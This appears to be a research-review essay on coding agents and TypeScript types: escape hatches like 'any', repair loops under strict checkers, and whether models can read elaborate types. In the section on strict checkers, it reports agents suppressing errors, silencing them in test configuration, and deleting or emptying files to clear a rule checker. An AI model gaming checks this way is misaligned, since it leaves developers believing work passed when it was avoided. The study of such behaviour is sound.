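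The result for `any` is compatible with agents writing more elaborate types, even though `any` makes for very simple signatures. An elaborate return type can require an escape hatch, as it did in `getPath`, so an author who writes more such types will often need more escape hatches. High counts of both elaborate types and escape hatches could mean that agents write elaborate types and then assert that the code matches them, or that they use elaborate types in some places and `any` in others. Which is more common depends partly on how agents respond when the checker rejects their code.

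### Larger changes and different projects

Lee and colleagues don't report adjusting for pull request size. A larger change is more likely to include each feature at least once, even if its author writes in the same style.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten features on the list has a 27% chance of appearing in any changed file, independently of the others. A pull request that changes one file would contain 2.7 features on average, and one that changes three files would contain 10 × (1 − 0.73³), or about 6.1. These averages are close to the reported ones for people and agents, though the two pull requests differ only in size. The count of `any` is even more sensitive to size because it includes every use, so a change nine times as long would be expected to have nine times as many.

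There is some evidence that agents submit larger changes. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding to this effect. It also examines 654 rejected pull requests from AIDev, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Eight of the agents' pull requests were rejected for being too large, compared with none of the people's. Seven of those eight were from Claude Code, which also had the highest feature count in Lee's study. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they make size a serious alternative explanation.

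The kind of work could matter as well, because adding a feature usually requires more new types than fixing a bug. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an earlier description of the dataset, sorted pull requests by purpose. New features made up 49.5% of the pull requests from Claude Code, 41.7% from Cursor, 35.8% from Devin, 29.7% from GitHub Copilot and 28.4% from OpenAI Codex. Lee's feature counts put the five agents in the same order. The differences between agents may therefore reflect what people ask them to do, although the percentages cover all programming languages and a smaller set of projects.

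However, the kind of work doesn't explain the gap between agents and people. New features made up 29.4% of people's pull requests, almost the same as GitHub Copilot's share, but Copilot's type-related pull requests had more than twice as many advanced type features as people's did.

The two groups also came from partly different projects. The human pull requests were sampled from projects with at least 500 stars. Li and colleagues later extended the ag
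part of the dataset to projects with more than 100 stars, but *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) still gives the same figures for the human part, 6,618 pull requests from 2,515 developers. If less popular projects are less strict about `any`, for example, agents would appear to use it more just because more of their pull requests came from those projects.

The dataset labels a pull request as human if it has no visible trace of an agent, but some of the people who wrote these presumably used a language model anyway. This would tend to make the human and agent groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger than the reported one.

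A more basic uncertainty is whether the data on human code is complete. AIDev includes the changed lines for the agents' pull requests but not for the people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) describe fetching the missing data from GitHub. Lee and colleagues don't describe how they obtained it. If some of the human changes were incomplete, the human counts would be too low.

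They also label 33,596 agent pull requests as TypeScript, but that is the size of the whole curated part, and *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) lists Python, Go, C# and JavaScript among that part's five most common languages. The filter would have removed code in other languages, so this doesn't invalidate the final comparison. But without the number of TypeScript pull requests, we can't tell what share of agents' TypeScript changes are about types.

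Lee and colleagues have published their programs and filtered data, so other researchers could settle much of this without collecting new code. They could parse each change, count conditional and mapped types separately from assertions, and divide the counts by the number of lines added. They could also compare agents and people within the same project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) balances its comparison of ordinary code by using 2,275 merged pull requests each from agents and people, and leaving out any quarter that had pull requests from only one group.

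### Did maintainers prefer the agents' changes?

Lee and colleagues call it surprising that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests but only 25.3% of the people's. They suggest that projects might be accepting type problems that will make the code harder to maintain later, though they warn that agents and people may have worked on different tasks. The percentages of rejected pull requests, which they also report, change the picture. The last two rows here follow from the first two by arithmetic:

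| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted people's work far more often than agents' work. Agents have the higher acceptance rate in the original comparison only because the total includes human pull requests with no recorded outcome, which make up nearly three quarters of all human pull requests. The paper doesn't explain this.

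About 194 human pull requests in Lee's sample have no outcome. These pull requests are unlikely to have all been open, and it seems more likely that some outcomes were missing from the data. Nakashima and colleagues used a version of AIDev from the same month and counted 6,149 closed human pull requests, which leaves 469 open out of 6,618. If all of the pull requests without outcomes were open, type-related TypeScript changes would make up about 41% of the open human pull requests but about 4% of all human pull requests.

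The reported statistics don't fit the sample either. Lee and colleagues give a test statistic (χ² = 27.52) and an effect size (Cramér's V = 0.32). For a comparison of two groups, V² equals χ² divided by the number of cases, so these values imply about 269 pull requests, but the two groups together have 814. The human group has 269, so the mismatch might come from a simple slip, but the printed numbers aren't enough to confirm that.

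The recalculated rates are closer to other results from the same dataset. For closed pull requests in all languages, Nakashima and colleagues report acceptance rates of 85.8% for OpenAI Codex, 82.6% for people, 74.6% for Cursor, 71.3% for Claude Code, 55.5% for Devin and 55.0% for GitHub Copilot. In projects with at least 500 stars, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 accepted agent pull requests out of 11,048 closed ones, or 61%. An overall rate of 52% for agents is therefore plausible. The rate of 91% for people is less reliable because it is based on only about 75 pull requests.

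Even correct acceptance rates wouldn't show what reviewers thought of the types. Of those 11,048 closed pull requests, 1,249 had no comment from a person. Nakashima and colleagues found no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejected pull requests they examined. They found only one, from GitHub Copilot, that was rejected because its solution was more complex than it needed to be. Excessive complexity may be rare, or reviewers who see it may close the pull request without saying why.

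### Whether generated code is more complex in general

Studies of ordinary generated code might suggest what to expect from types, but their results disagree, mostly because the studies compare different things and measure them differently.

Whether models write more complex code than people can depend on the programming language, even when the problems are the same. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models solve 200 programming-contest problems, 32 times each, and compared the results with solutions that people had submitted before 2020. They measured cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decision points in a program plus one. All but one of the models wrote less complex code than people did in C and C++, but every model wrote more complex code in Python. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be more accustomed to solving such problems in C and C++.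 Since the results differed between languages, a result for one language can't be assumed to hold for TypeScript.

The size of the task matters too. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared whole Java projects instead of short solutions, using a university assignment to program Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between "houses" and "stores". Three models, including GPT-5.4, wrote the game 90 times with each of three prompts. Their projects were generally smaller and less complex than those of postgraduate students, but they often lacked classes for basic parts of the game, such as a house or a player. More specific advice in the prompt helped, but the students' projects still represented more of these parts.

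This is almost the opposite of elaborate typing. A `House` class is a simple, precise type, and without it a reader may have to work out that a certain number in a list stands for the seeds in a house. Code can therefore score as less complex because it leaves out types that would have helped the reader. Zhang and colleagues also found that student projects written after language models became common were closer to the generated ones on many measures, so a human comparison group from 2025 may already share some traits with generated code.

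Measures that depend on human judgment give a different result. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared Python functions from five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with human solutions to the same 2,735 tasks. They scored readability with a statistical model that agrees with human ratings about three quarters of the time. Overall, the generated code was about as readable as the human code, scoring only very slightly higher.

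Ye and colleagues then looked at pairs of solutions to see what was wrong with the less readable one. The most common fault in generated code was excessive complexity, which includes convoluted logic, deep nesting and needlessly complicated mechanisms. They recorded it 48 times in generated code and 41 times in human code. Because human code was the less readable one in 733 of the 1,000 pairs, complexity probably accounts for a larger share of the poor generated code than of the poor human code. It ranks first in generated code partly because the models rarely made the most common human mistakes, missing comments and inconsistent style.

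Ye's and Xu's results don't really conflict. Ye and Xu both found some sign of extra complexity in Python, and Xu's lower scores came from C and C++. A person can also see that a solution is needlessly complicated even if it has few decision points, for example because it passes a value through several variables that all do the same job.

More importantly, cyclomatic complexity wouldn't detect an elaborate type. `getPath` has one loop, so its complexity is 2, whether it returns `any` or `PathValue<T, P>`. If the measure also counted the three tests in `PathValue`, the type alone would score 4. An agent could write simple functions with very complicated signatures, and a tool that measured only the functions would rate its code as simple. According to the summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a case study of a single project found that agents' pull requests changed the complexity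 of the code less often than people's did. The study has the same limitation, so this finding doesn't show how the project's types changed.

### Newer agents and other languages

AIDev stops at 1 August 2025, so Lee's results describe agents from the first half of that year. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, which appeared in October 2026, still relies on it. Ye and Zhang tested newer models, but on Python functions and a Java assignment rather than on pull requests to existing TypeScript projects. An agent in such a project can copy the types it finds there, and its user may have given it rules about types. Lee and colleagues didn't examine the effect of such rules. Ye and colleagues found that adding style instructions or constraints to a very short prompt made Python code more readable, so a project's rules could plausibly affect its types too.

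Lee's method would also need changes to work on Haskell, Scala or Rust. Haskell has no everyday equivalent of `any`, so a count of escape hatches would mean something different there. In Scala, a text-pattern search would miss the arguments that the compiler inserts, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

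## What do agents do when a strict checker rejects their code?

When a strict checker rejects their code, agents in the studies so far have mostly suppressed the error, skipped the step that caused it, or deleted the file. Strict checkers might also explain elaborate types in generated code, if agents start with something simple and add type machinery until the errors stop. The researchers didn't count elaborate types, so their results can't rule this out.

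Lee and colleagues infer from their counts of `any` and other constructs that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound types. They compared finished pull requests and didn't vary how strict the projects were. The finished code doesn't show whether an agent added an `any` after an error or wrote it in its first draft.

### The repair loop

Coding agents usually deal with type errors in a loop:

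1. The agent writes or edits some code.
2. It runs the type checker, or the software around it does.
3. It reads the errors as text.
4. It edits the code and runs the checker again.
5. It stops when no errors remain or when it reaches a limit on attempts.

*Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple repair loop. A program sends a language model the annotated code and the errors from mypy, a Python type checker, and repeats this until the code passes or the attempts run out. The model's instructions are to produce code that mypy can validate and to make "reasonable assumptions" about ambiguous types. The model doesn't have to return its reasoning, so people reading the code see the assumptions without an explanation.

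This loop ends when the code passes the checker, whether or not its types are readable. Passing is also weak evidence that the code works. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), which reported the 94% figure that GitHub's article quotes, describes a system that prevents many type errors by blocking, as a model writes, any text that can't lead to a well-typed program. In tests with fairly small open models, the system cut compilation errors in newly written TypeScript by more than half, but the number of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. When the models repaired code that hadn't compiled, the number of working repairs rose by 37% on average.

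The timing of the check also matters. Ronacher (2025), in *In Support Of Shitty Types*, reports that adding a type check made agents perform worse in his tests. The agent got its code running before it checked the types, perhaps long before. It then started fixing type errors, sometimes went in circles, and used up a lot of its context, the limited text a model can take into account. Checking after every edit used even more. Ronacher gives no figures and was using agents from mid-2025, but his account shows how a late check could lead to a long series of type-only changes.

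Others prefer to check code early. Pyrefly's developers, who have an interest in its adoption, recommend the Python type checker for an agent's loop because it is fast enough for small, repeated fixes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lighter check. After each edit to a Python file, the software looks only for simple problems, such as syntax errors and undefined names, and adds them to the text the agent reads next. It also looks for runs of identical actions to detect when an agent is stuck. This test would miss an agent that tried a slightly different type each time, although that agent might be just as stuck.

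One company's records are weak evidence that checking code while the agent is still working helps. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), fixes made up 41.7% of commits for TypeScript work and 48.4% for Python work. After the company switched to a weaker local model, the shares rose to 63.3% and 86.8%. The compiler may have caught mistakes before they needed a separate commit, but neither difference between the languages was statistically significant.

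### One error, five repairs

The same error can lead to very different code. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, describe a system in which a second language model reviews an agent's work as it goes along and suggests corrections. In one of their cases, the agent was adding a function to the code of the email service Proton Mail. The function takes the ID of a label and returns it unchanged if it belongs to a built-in mailbox, such as the inbox. For a label that the user created, it returns `"custom"`. Simplified, the code was:

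```ts
enum Mailbox { Inbox = "0", Drafts = "1" }

function getLabelId(id: string): string {
  return Object.values(Mailbox).includes(id) ? id : "custom";
}
```

An enum is a fixed set of named values, and `Object.values(Mailbox)` lists the values `"0"` and `"1"`. The function works, but the checker rejects `includes(id)` because `id` can be any text and the list contains only mailbox IDs. TypeScript doesn't let code search a list for a value whose type is broader than the type of its elements. An agent could respond in at least five ways.

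The agent could change the logic, which is the best repair when the error points to a real mistake, but here the logic is already right and a change may break it. For example, the test `id in Mailbox` passes the type check, but it looks for the names `Inbox` and `Drafts` instead of the IDs, so the function would return `"custom"` for every built-in mailbox. Mei's agent had written this test earlier and moved on to another file before the reviewing model caught it. The checker only confirms that the test is valid and gives true or false, so a reviewer has to verify what the function returns for `"0"`.

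The agent could also narrow the value with a runtime test:

```ts
function isMailbox(id: string): id is Mailbox {
  return id === Mailbox.Inbox || id === Mailbox.Drafts;
}
```

With the return type `id is Mailbox`, the checker treats `id` as a mailbox ID wherever the test succeeds, so `getLabelId` can use `isMailbox(id)` as its condition. The checker doesn't verify that the function body justifies that return type. A reviewer has to confirm that the test covers every mailbox, and anyone who adds a mailbox later has to remember to extend the test.

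Widening a declared type takes one extra line:

```ts
const ids: readonly string[] = Object.values(Mailbox);
return ids.includes(id) ? id : "custom";
```

The checker now treats the line as a search for text in a list of text, and it confirms that every mailbox ID is text. A reviewer only has to verify that no later code needs `ids` to have the narrower type, which is easy to see in a function this short. The agent had fixed a related error in the same file, then moved on to searching other code while this error was still on screen. The reviewing model suggested the annotation, the agent added it, and the error disappeared. Mei and colleagues chose the case to show their system succeeding, so it isn't evidence of how often agents find the simple repair by themselves.

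With an escape hatch, the agent would write `includes(id as Mailbox)`. The checker then treats `id` as a mailbox ID, although the line is meant to check whether it is one. This is harmless at runtime because `includes` returns false for other text, but the reviewer has to verify that no code outside this expression relies on the assertion.

Finally, the agent could add generic and conditional machinery:

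```ts
type LabelId<S extends string> = S extends `${Mailbox}` ? S : "custom";

function getLabelId<S extends string>(id: S): LabelId<S> {
  const ids: readonly string[] = Object.values(Mailbox);
  return (ids.includes(id) ? id : "custom") as LabelId<S>;
}
```

The template literal type turns the enum into the union `"0" | "1"`. The checker correctly computes `"0"` for `getLabelId("0")` and `"custom"` for `getLabelId("work")`. But a real program usually has the ID in a variable of type `string`. Because `string` isn't assignable to `"0" | "1"`, the result type is `"custom"` even if the variable holds the ID of the inbox. If the caller compares the result with `"0"`, the checker reports that the two can never be equal, and the agent has a new error to repair.

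A reviewer of this version has to work through the conditional type, try it with both a plain `string` and fixed text, and compare it with the function body, which still needs an assertion. The annotation on `ids`, not the added type code, removed the original error.

### Suppressing, skipping and deleting

Agents suppress many errors when their instructions allow it. In *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 added type checking to two JavaScript repositories with 81,000 lines of code. The checker reported 633 errors, and the agents dealt with all of them in about 20 minutes, work that had taken an experienced developer a full day. Over three runs, they inserted an average of 409 suppression comments, about two for every three original errors. Pohle counts 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable, for example where agents suppressed an error in several places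 instead of fixing its source.

This doesn't show that agents prefer suppression. Pohle told the agents to add types in comments where possible and to suppress any error they couldn't resolve without changing what the program does. After every edit, a tool converted the code to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original, and alerted the agent to any difference, so changing the logic or adding a runtime test would have triggered an alert. Agents could still have written elaborate types, because TypeScript reads generic and conditional types from comments in JavaScript files. Pohle used only minimal checking and doesn't report how complicated the types were.

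Stricter checks for null values can lead to a different shortcut. Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, worked on 1,119 errors from a checker that looks for possible null values in Java. They found that a language model often takes "the path of least resistance" to satisfy the checker. In their example, a method moves something to the center of a user's map, but the map may be missing. A model given a simple prompt made the method return without doing anything when there was no map, while code elsewhere in the project used a default position. Both solutions satisfy the checker, and a reviewer who knows only the changed method can't tell which one the project needs.

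Karimipour and colleagues built a tool, NullRepair, that finds such examples in the project and shows them to the model. It removed 63% of the errors. A single prompt removed 72% and a general coding agent removed 78%, but their changes made tests fail in 8 of the 12 projects. With NullRepair, all tests passed in 10 of the 12, and at least 98% passed in the other two. Ranking the three approaches by errors removed would therefore have favored the two that broke more programs.

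Suppressing an error can be the right decision, because checkers also reject correct code. NullRepair suppresses errors that it classifies as false alarms, and *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is real and then either fixes or suppresses it. A suppression is easier to review when it is next to the code, but it may be somewhere else. In a case from *Mid-Harness* (2026), a TypeScript error stopped a test suite, and the agent wasn't allowed to edit the test files. Two possible actions both tried to silence the error in the test configuration. A language model scored them 3 and 9, and only the higher-scoring one used a setting that exists. A search of the code for `any` or suppression comments would not find that change.

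Agents sometimes remove an error by removing the code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, had three Claude models repair pull requests that broke project rules, such as which part of a program may import which. A checker from Wynter's own company told the agents where the violations were. In up to 29 of 125 runs per model, the agent cleared them by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added. Wynter then compared these runs with others in which the checker also objected to missing files:

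| Runs that removed the feature, out of 125 | Missing files ignored | Missing files reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 0 |

Reporting the missing files also raised the share of successful repairs by 8 to 21 percentage points, a significant difference for two of the three models. So when Wynter removed an easy way to avoid the work, the agents mostly did it properly instead of finding a stranger workaround. The rules weren't about types, and the agents had no compiler, so a ban on `any` could have a different effect. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent without escape hatches will resort to elaborate types.

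### Other causes of elaborate types

An agent may write elaborate types because the surrounding code is full of them. NullRepair worked as well as it did partly because the model followed examples from the same project. This helps when the examples are good, but an agent adding a function to a library like TanStack Form would probably copy its long lists of type parameters, whatever the compiler settings.

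Users also ask for such types. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. One published skill, Playbooks' *TypeScript Advanced Types*, teaches conditional, mapped and template literal types. Its stated uses include form validation, web service clients and moving JavaScript code to TypeScript, all fairly ordinary tasks. It advises agents to "use simple types when possible", but nearly all its examples are about the advanced ones.

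An agent might learn from the skill's example of a web service client, where the `request` method has nested conditional types in its signature and `return {} as any` as its body, although the skill lists overuse of `any` as a pitfall. The example also doesn't compile, because the class requires every address to support all four request methods (`GET`, `POST`, `PUT` and `DELETE`) and neither of the example's two addresses does. A person could easily miss this mismatch, since the two type definitions involved each look reasonable.

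The task itself can require an elaborate type. The blog BeyondIT informally tested several coding agents by asking for a type-safe sorting function with access to nested keys, which would need something like `PathValue` whatever the checker's settings. The kind of work GitHub Copilot did may also explain why it was the only agent in Lee's study that removed `any` more often than it added it. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Copilot was also the only one of the five agents with more bug fixes than new features, although with so few agents the overlap may be a coincidence.

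Bans on `any` and suppression comments are the cause closest to the original claim. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* describes suppression comments as "always unsafe" and offers a rule that reports them. It prefers `@ts-expect-error` to `@ts-ignore`, because `@ts-expect-error` causes an error when there is nothing to suppress. Some rules for agents go further. PasteCode, an anonymous site that I mention only as an example, says work is finished when the compiler reports no errors and a text search finds no `any` and no suppression comments without an approved reason.

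These rules wouldn't force an agent to write an elaborate type for `getLabelId`, because the one-line annotation satisfies all of them. For `getPath`, an agent that can't use `any` has to choose between returning `unknown` and writing something like `PathValue`. So a ban is most likely to produce elaborate types where no simple type is accurate, especially if the user has also asked for precise results.

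An agent's log can help distinguish these causes. If a conditional type appears in the first draft, before any check has run, the repair loop didn't produce it. If the agent started with a simple type and added conditions after each error, the checker is a much more plausible cause. Finished pull requests like those in Lee's study don't preserve this history.

### An experiment that would test the claim

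A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks under four combinations of settings:

| | `any` allowed | `any` banned |
|---|---|---|
| Loose compiler flags | Neither pressure | Only the ban |
| Strict compiler flags | Only the flags | Both pressures |

The strict flags and the ban on `any` need to be turned on and off separately, because the flags cause more errors while the ban removes an easy way to get rid of them. If strict flags alone lead agents to write elaborate types, such types should become more common even where `any` is allowed. If they become more common only when the flags and the ban are both on, the problem is the combination, and a team could keep its strict flags and allow a few documented escape hatches. If elaborate types are equally common in all four combinations, the cause is probably the task, the instructions, or the existing code.

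The ban should include suppression comments, or agents could replace one escape hatch with another. The settings files should be read-only, as the rule files were in Wynter's experiment. The original code should also pass under the strictest settings, so that every error comes from the agent's own work. In Mei's case, 31 errors remained in other files after the agent had fixed its own, which would make a loop with a target of zero errors hard to interpret.

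Researchers should include tasks where a simple type is accurate, like `getLabelId`, and tasks where no simple type is accurate, like `getPath`. They should count elaborate types separately from escape hatches, in both the first draft and the final version. Hidden tests would show whether the program works. Each task needs several runs because agents' answers vary. Wynter ran every pull request five times in each configuration and treated the pull request as the unit of comparison, since runs on the same task tend to have similar results.

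Nobody appears to have published an experiment on what agents do when a strict checker rejects their code. *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, March 2026) comes closest. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a small version of Git 20 times in each of 15 language setups, including ordinary Python and fully annotated Python that had to pass mypy's strict mode. All runs in both Python setups passed the tests. The strict version took 125 seconds instead of 75, cost $0.57 instead of $0.38, and was 326 lines long instead of 235.

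Some of those extra lines may be simple annotations, and others may be definitions that a reader has to study. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers about that bias, didn't analyze all the code in detail. The comparison combines an instruction to write types with a checker that rejects bad ones, so it can't separate their effects. Endoh has published the generated programs, so someone could count the kinds of types in them. But Python's type notation allows much less computation than TypeScript's, so finding few elaborate types in the Python programs wouldn't show that agents write few in TypeScript.

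*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared five models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, controlling for problem difficulty. Agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile in languages they were less familiar with. This shows where long repair loops are likely, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a strict checker, because the languages differ in many other ways.

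Pohle plans to use the same two repositories again, first requiring explicit types where the checker would otherwise fall back on `any`, then turning on full strict checking. The planned measurements include how much of the code has types, whether the types are correct, and how much cleanup they need. Counting conditional types and type parameters at each stage would add little work and give the first direct evidence on whether stricter flags make an agent's types more elaborate.

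## Can language models read elaborate types?

Asking a language model to explain an unreadable type is a common suggestion, but it works only if models usually read such types correctly or reviewers can easily check the explanations. For example, a model might say that `PathValue` gives the type of the value at the end of a dotted path. That is right for most inputs, but it leaves out the optional `user`, for which the type gives `never`. A reviewer who can't trace the type won't notice the omission.

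### Haskell signatures with and without names

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, present TF-Bench, a set of 188 tasks that ask a model for the type of a Haskell function. Each task contains the function's code and the signatures of the functions it calls, all from Haskell's standard library. One task is about `break`, which splits a list at the first element that passes a test. With longer names for some type parameters and the lines in a different order, it is:

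```haskell
span :: (item -> Bool) -> [item] -> ([item], [item])
not  :: Bool -> Bool
(.)  :: (y -> z) -> (x -> y) -> x -> z

break p = span (not . p)
```

The dot combines two functions, so `not . p` applies `p` and then reverses the answer. A reader can work out the type of `break` in three steps:

1. `span` first needs a test of type `item -> Bool`, and here that test is `not . p`.
2. `not` accepts only a `Bool`, so `p` must take an `item` and return a `Bool`.
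3. `span` still needs a list, and then returns a pair of lists.

The answer is therefore `(item -> Bool) -> [item] -> ([item], [item])`. None of the steps depends on what the functions are called, or on what a `Bool` is. He and colleagues used this to make a second version of every task, in which a program replaces all the meaningful names. `Bool` becomes `T1`, `span` becomes `f2`, `not` becomes `f3` and the dot becomes `f4`. The signatures change in the same way, and the definition of `break` is now:

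```haskell
f1 p = f2 (f3 `f4` p)
```

The correct answer is the same type with different names, `(t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])`. The researchers grade each answer by putting it into a small program that compiles only if the model's signature equals the correct one.

They tested 64 models, and scores fell sharply without the names. These are some of the stronger ones, with the date of the version tested:

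| Model | Version | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 85% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 90% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 87% | 52% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 90% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 83% | 52% |

The fall suggests that models get much of their accuracy from names. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, because the library's code is old and public, and a model may recall the signature of `break`. But when the researchers tested three older models by changing one kind of name at a time, replacing type names such as `Bool` lowered accuracy more than replacing function names. Recall of well-known functions is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

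Training on code could increase a model's reliance on names. Codestral, a version of a Mistral model trained further on code, scored 63% with names and 11% without them, while the original model scored 61% and 20%.

But the version without names is also harder to read. In the `break` task, `t1` and `T1` mean different things and differ only in capitalization. People would probably make more mistakes too, but the paper has no human scores for comparison. Models also did better when they could reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 78% to 84% with names, and from 30% to 51% without.

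Misleading names are more worrying for a reviewer, and TF-Bench doesn't include them. If an agent writes a type called `PathValue` with a mistake in one branch, a model that relies on the name could describe the type the agent meant to write. One kind of error that He and colleagues found was a signature that is too general, for example because it treats an input and an output as unrelated when they must have the same type. The mistaken `T[keyof T]` in `get` loses a similar connection, and a model that overlooks such connections may not notice that one is missing.

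TF-Bench also has no type families or other type-level computation, so its signatures are much simpler than the elaborate types discussed here. No scores for 2026 models appear to be public, although anyone can run the tasks on a newer model with the *TF-Bench* package (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### Nested types in Python projects

In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 on 50 whole Python repositories. They removed the type annotations and asked each model to write them again, one file at a time. They then scored the results separately for similarity and consistency.

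The similarity measure, TypeSim, compares each type with the one the developers wrote. For simple types, it divides the number of operations both types support by the number that either supports. Whole numbers and decimal numbers score 0.6 because they support most of the same arithmetic, while whole numbers and text score 0.06. For nested types, it averages the outer and inner scores. `List` and `Sequence` score 0.7, so `List[int]` and `Sequence[float]` score (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65.

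The consistency measure, TypeCheck, is the number of errors that mypy reports for the finished project. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same similarity, 0.80 and 0.79, but GPT-4o's annotations caused an average of 366 errors per project and Claude's caused 127. The developers' own annotations caused 142. A low count is not always good, because mypy reports fewer errors when types are missing. Llama 3 8B caused only 188 errors, but it left out about half of the types.

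Dong and colleagues conclude that models struggle with complex nested types. Here `int` has one level, `list[int]` has two and `dict[str, list[int]]` has three. The averages for the nine models were:

| Levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 70% | 54% | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| TypeSim | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The large fall in exact matches doesn't show that each additional level is harder for models. Deep types may just offer more chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 70% chance of getting each level right, independently of the others, it would get all five right about 17% of the time, slightly worse than the real result.

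That is of little use to a reviewer, who needs the whole type to be right. An explanation that gives the type of `get(user, "age")` as "text or a number" instead of "a number" is close to the truth, but it hides exactly the mistake a reviewer should find.

Models also need to see enough of the project. When GPT-4o received three small repositories whole instead of one file at a time, its type errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4, and from 6 to 0. But its similarity scores got worse in two of the three, perhaps because useful details were harder to find in the longer text. *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (2025) also warns that a mistake about one type can spread to others. Mistakes can spread the same way in an explanation of a recursive type, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

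Newer models do much better on ordinary annotations. In *Prompt Less, Infer More*, Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026) removed the annotations from a tenth of the files in 12 TypyBench projects. A coding assistant using GPT-5.5 restored 93% of the 1,606 annotations correctly. This figure isn't comparable with TypeSim or the error counts. The test was also easier in one way, because the other files kept their types.

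It also provides little evidence about deep types. According to Dong's figures, the average depth in those 12 projects ranges from 1.1 to 1.7, so a model could get most annotations right while failing on nearly all the deep ones. Even a deep Python annotation usually just lists its parts, whereas `PathValue` has to be computed.

### TanStack Router and Go

In the August 2025 post about agents going in circles over type errors, Ronacher also describes giving agents the type declarations of TanStack Router, a library that connects web addresses to the pages of an application. By his account, the agents understood none of them. They guessed, sometimes badly, and when the type checker reported errors, they tried all kinds of changes that didn't help.

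Ronacher has long promoted expressive type systems, so his criticism doesn't come from a general dislike of them. But this is one programmer's experience with the models of mid-2025. He gives no figures and doesn't say which models he used or how many times he tried.

He found that agents worked much better with Go, a language with deliberately simple types. Go has no conditional or mapped types, and its interfaces are lists of methods:

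```go
type Named interface {
    Name() string
}
```

Any type with a `Name` method that returns text counts as `Named`. To check whether a type qualifies, a person or a model only has to compare two lists. Ronacher thinks this helps agents understand both the code they write and the libraries they use. He adds that a model needs only a rough idea of an object's type, and that it's more important that the type name in an error message matches the one in the source code. With computed types, the names often don't match. The error for the misspelled path in `getPath` mentions `never`, which doesn't appear in the call.

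The comparison with Go doesn't isolate the effect of simple types, because models may also have been trained on more consistent Go code, or had better tools for working with it. TypeScript programmers can write types as simple as `Named`, so a fairer test would give the same agent two versions of one TypeScript library, one with elaborate types and one with simple ones.

### The missing test on conditional types

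The public "type-challenges" collection of TypeScript exercises could supply harder questions. In these exercises, programmers write conditional, mapped and recursive types, and tests check their answers. Researchers could reverse the exercises by giving a model a finished type and an input, then asking what the type checker will compute. Nobody appears to have published such a reversed version, or any model's scores on the original exercises.

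Research on generated TypeScript can leave out such types. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) draws on roughly 100,000 programs to compare ordinary generation with a system that uses type rules to restrict what a model can write. The system doesn't support user-defined types, so it couldn't produce a definition like `PathValue`.

A model's success at writing programs is weak evidence that it can read elaborate types. In *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, a programmer's blog post from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved all 120 programming tasks at the first attempt, in 12 languages that included Haskell and Rust. This shows that they can satisfy a strict compiler on small programs, but they could choose their own types, and a puzzle rarely needs an elaborate one. They may read `PathValue` well, but the published tests can't show whether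 they do.

### Checking an explanation

A reviewer doesn't have to wait for better tests, because the compiler can check many claims about a type. If a model says that `PathValue` adds `undefined` when part of the path may be missing, the reviewer can turn this into a test with the `Assert` and `Equal` helpers:

```ts
type MaybeUser = { user?: { age: number } };
type Test = Assert<Equal<PathValue<MaybeUser, "user.age">, number | undefined>>;
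```

With the original `PathValue`, this causes a compile error, so the reviewer knows, without tracing the recursion, that either the explanation or the type is wrong. He et al. checked models' answers similarly, by letting a compiler decide whether each signature was correct.

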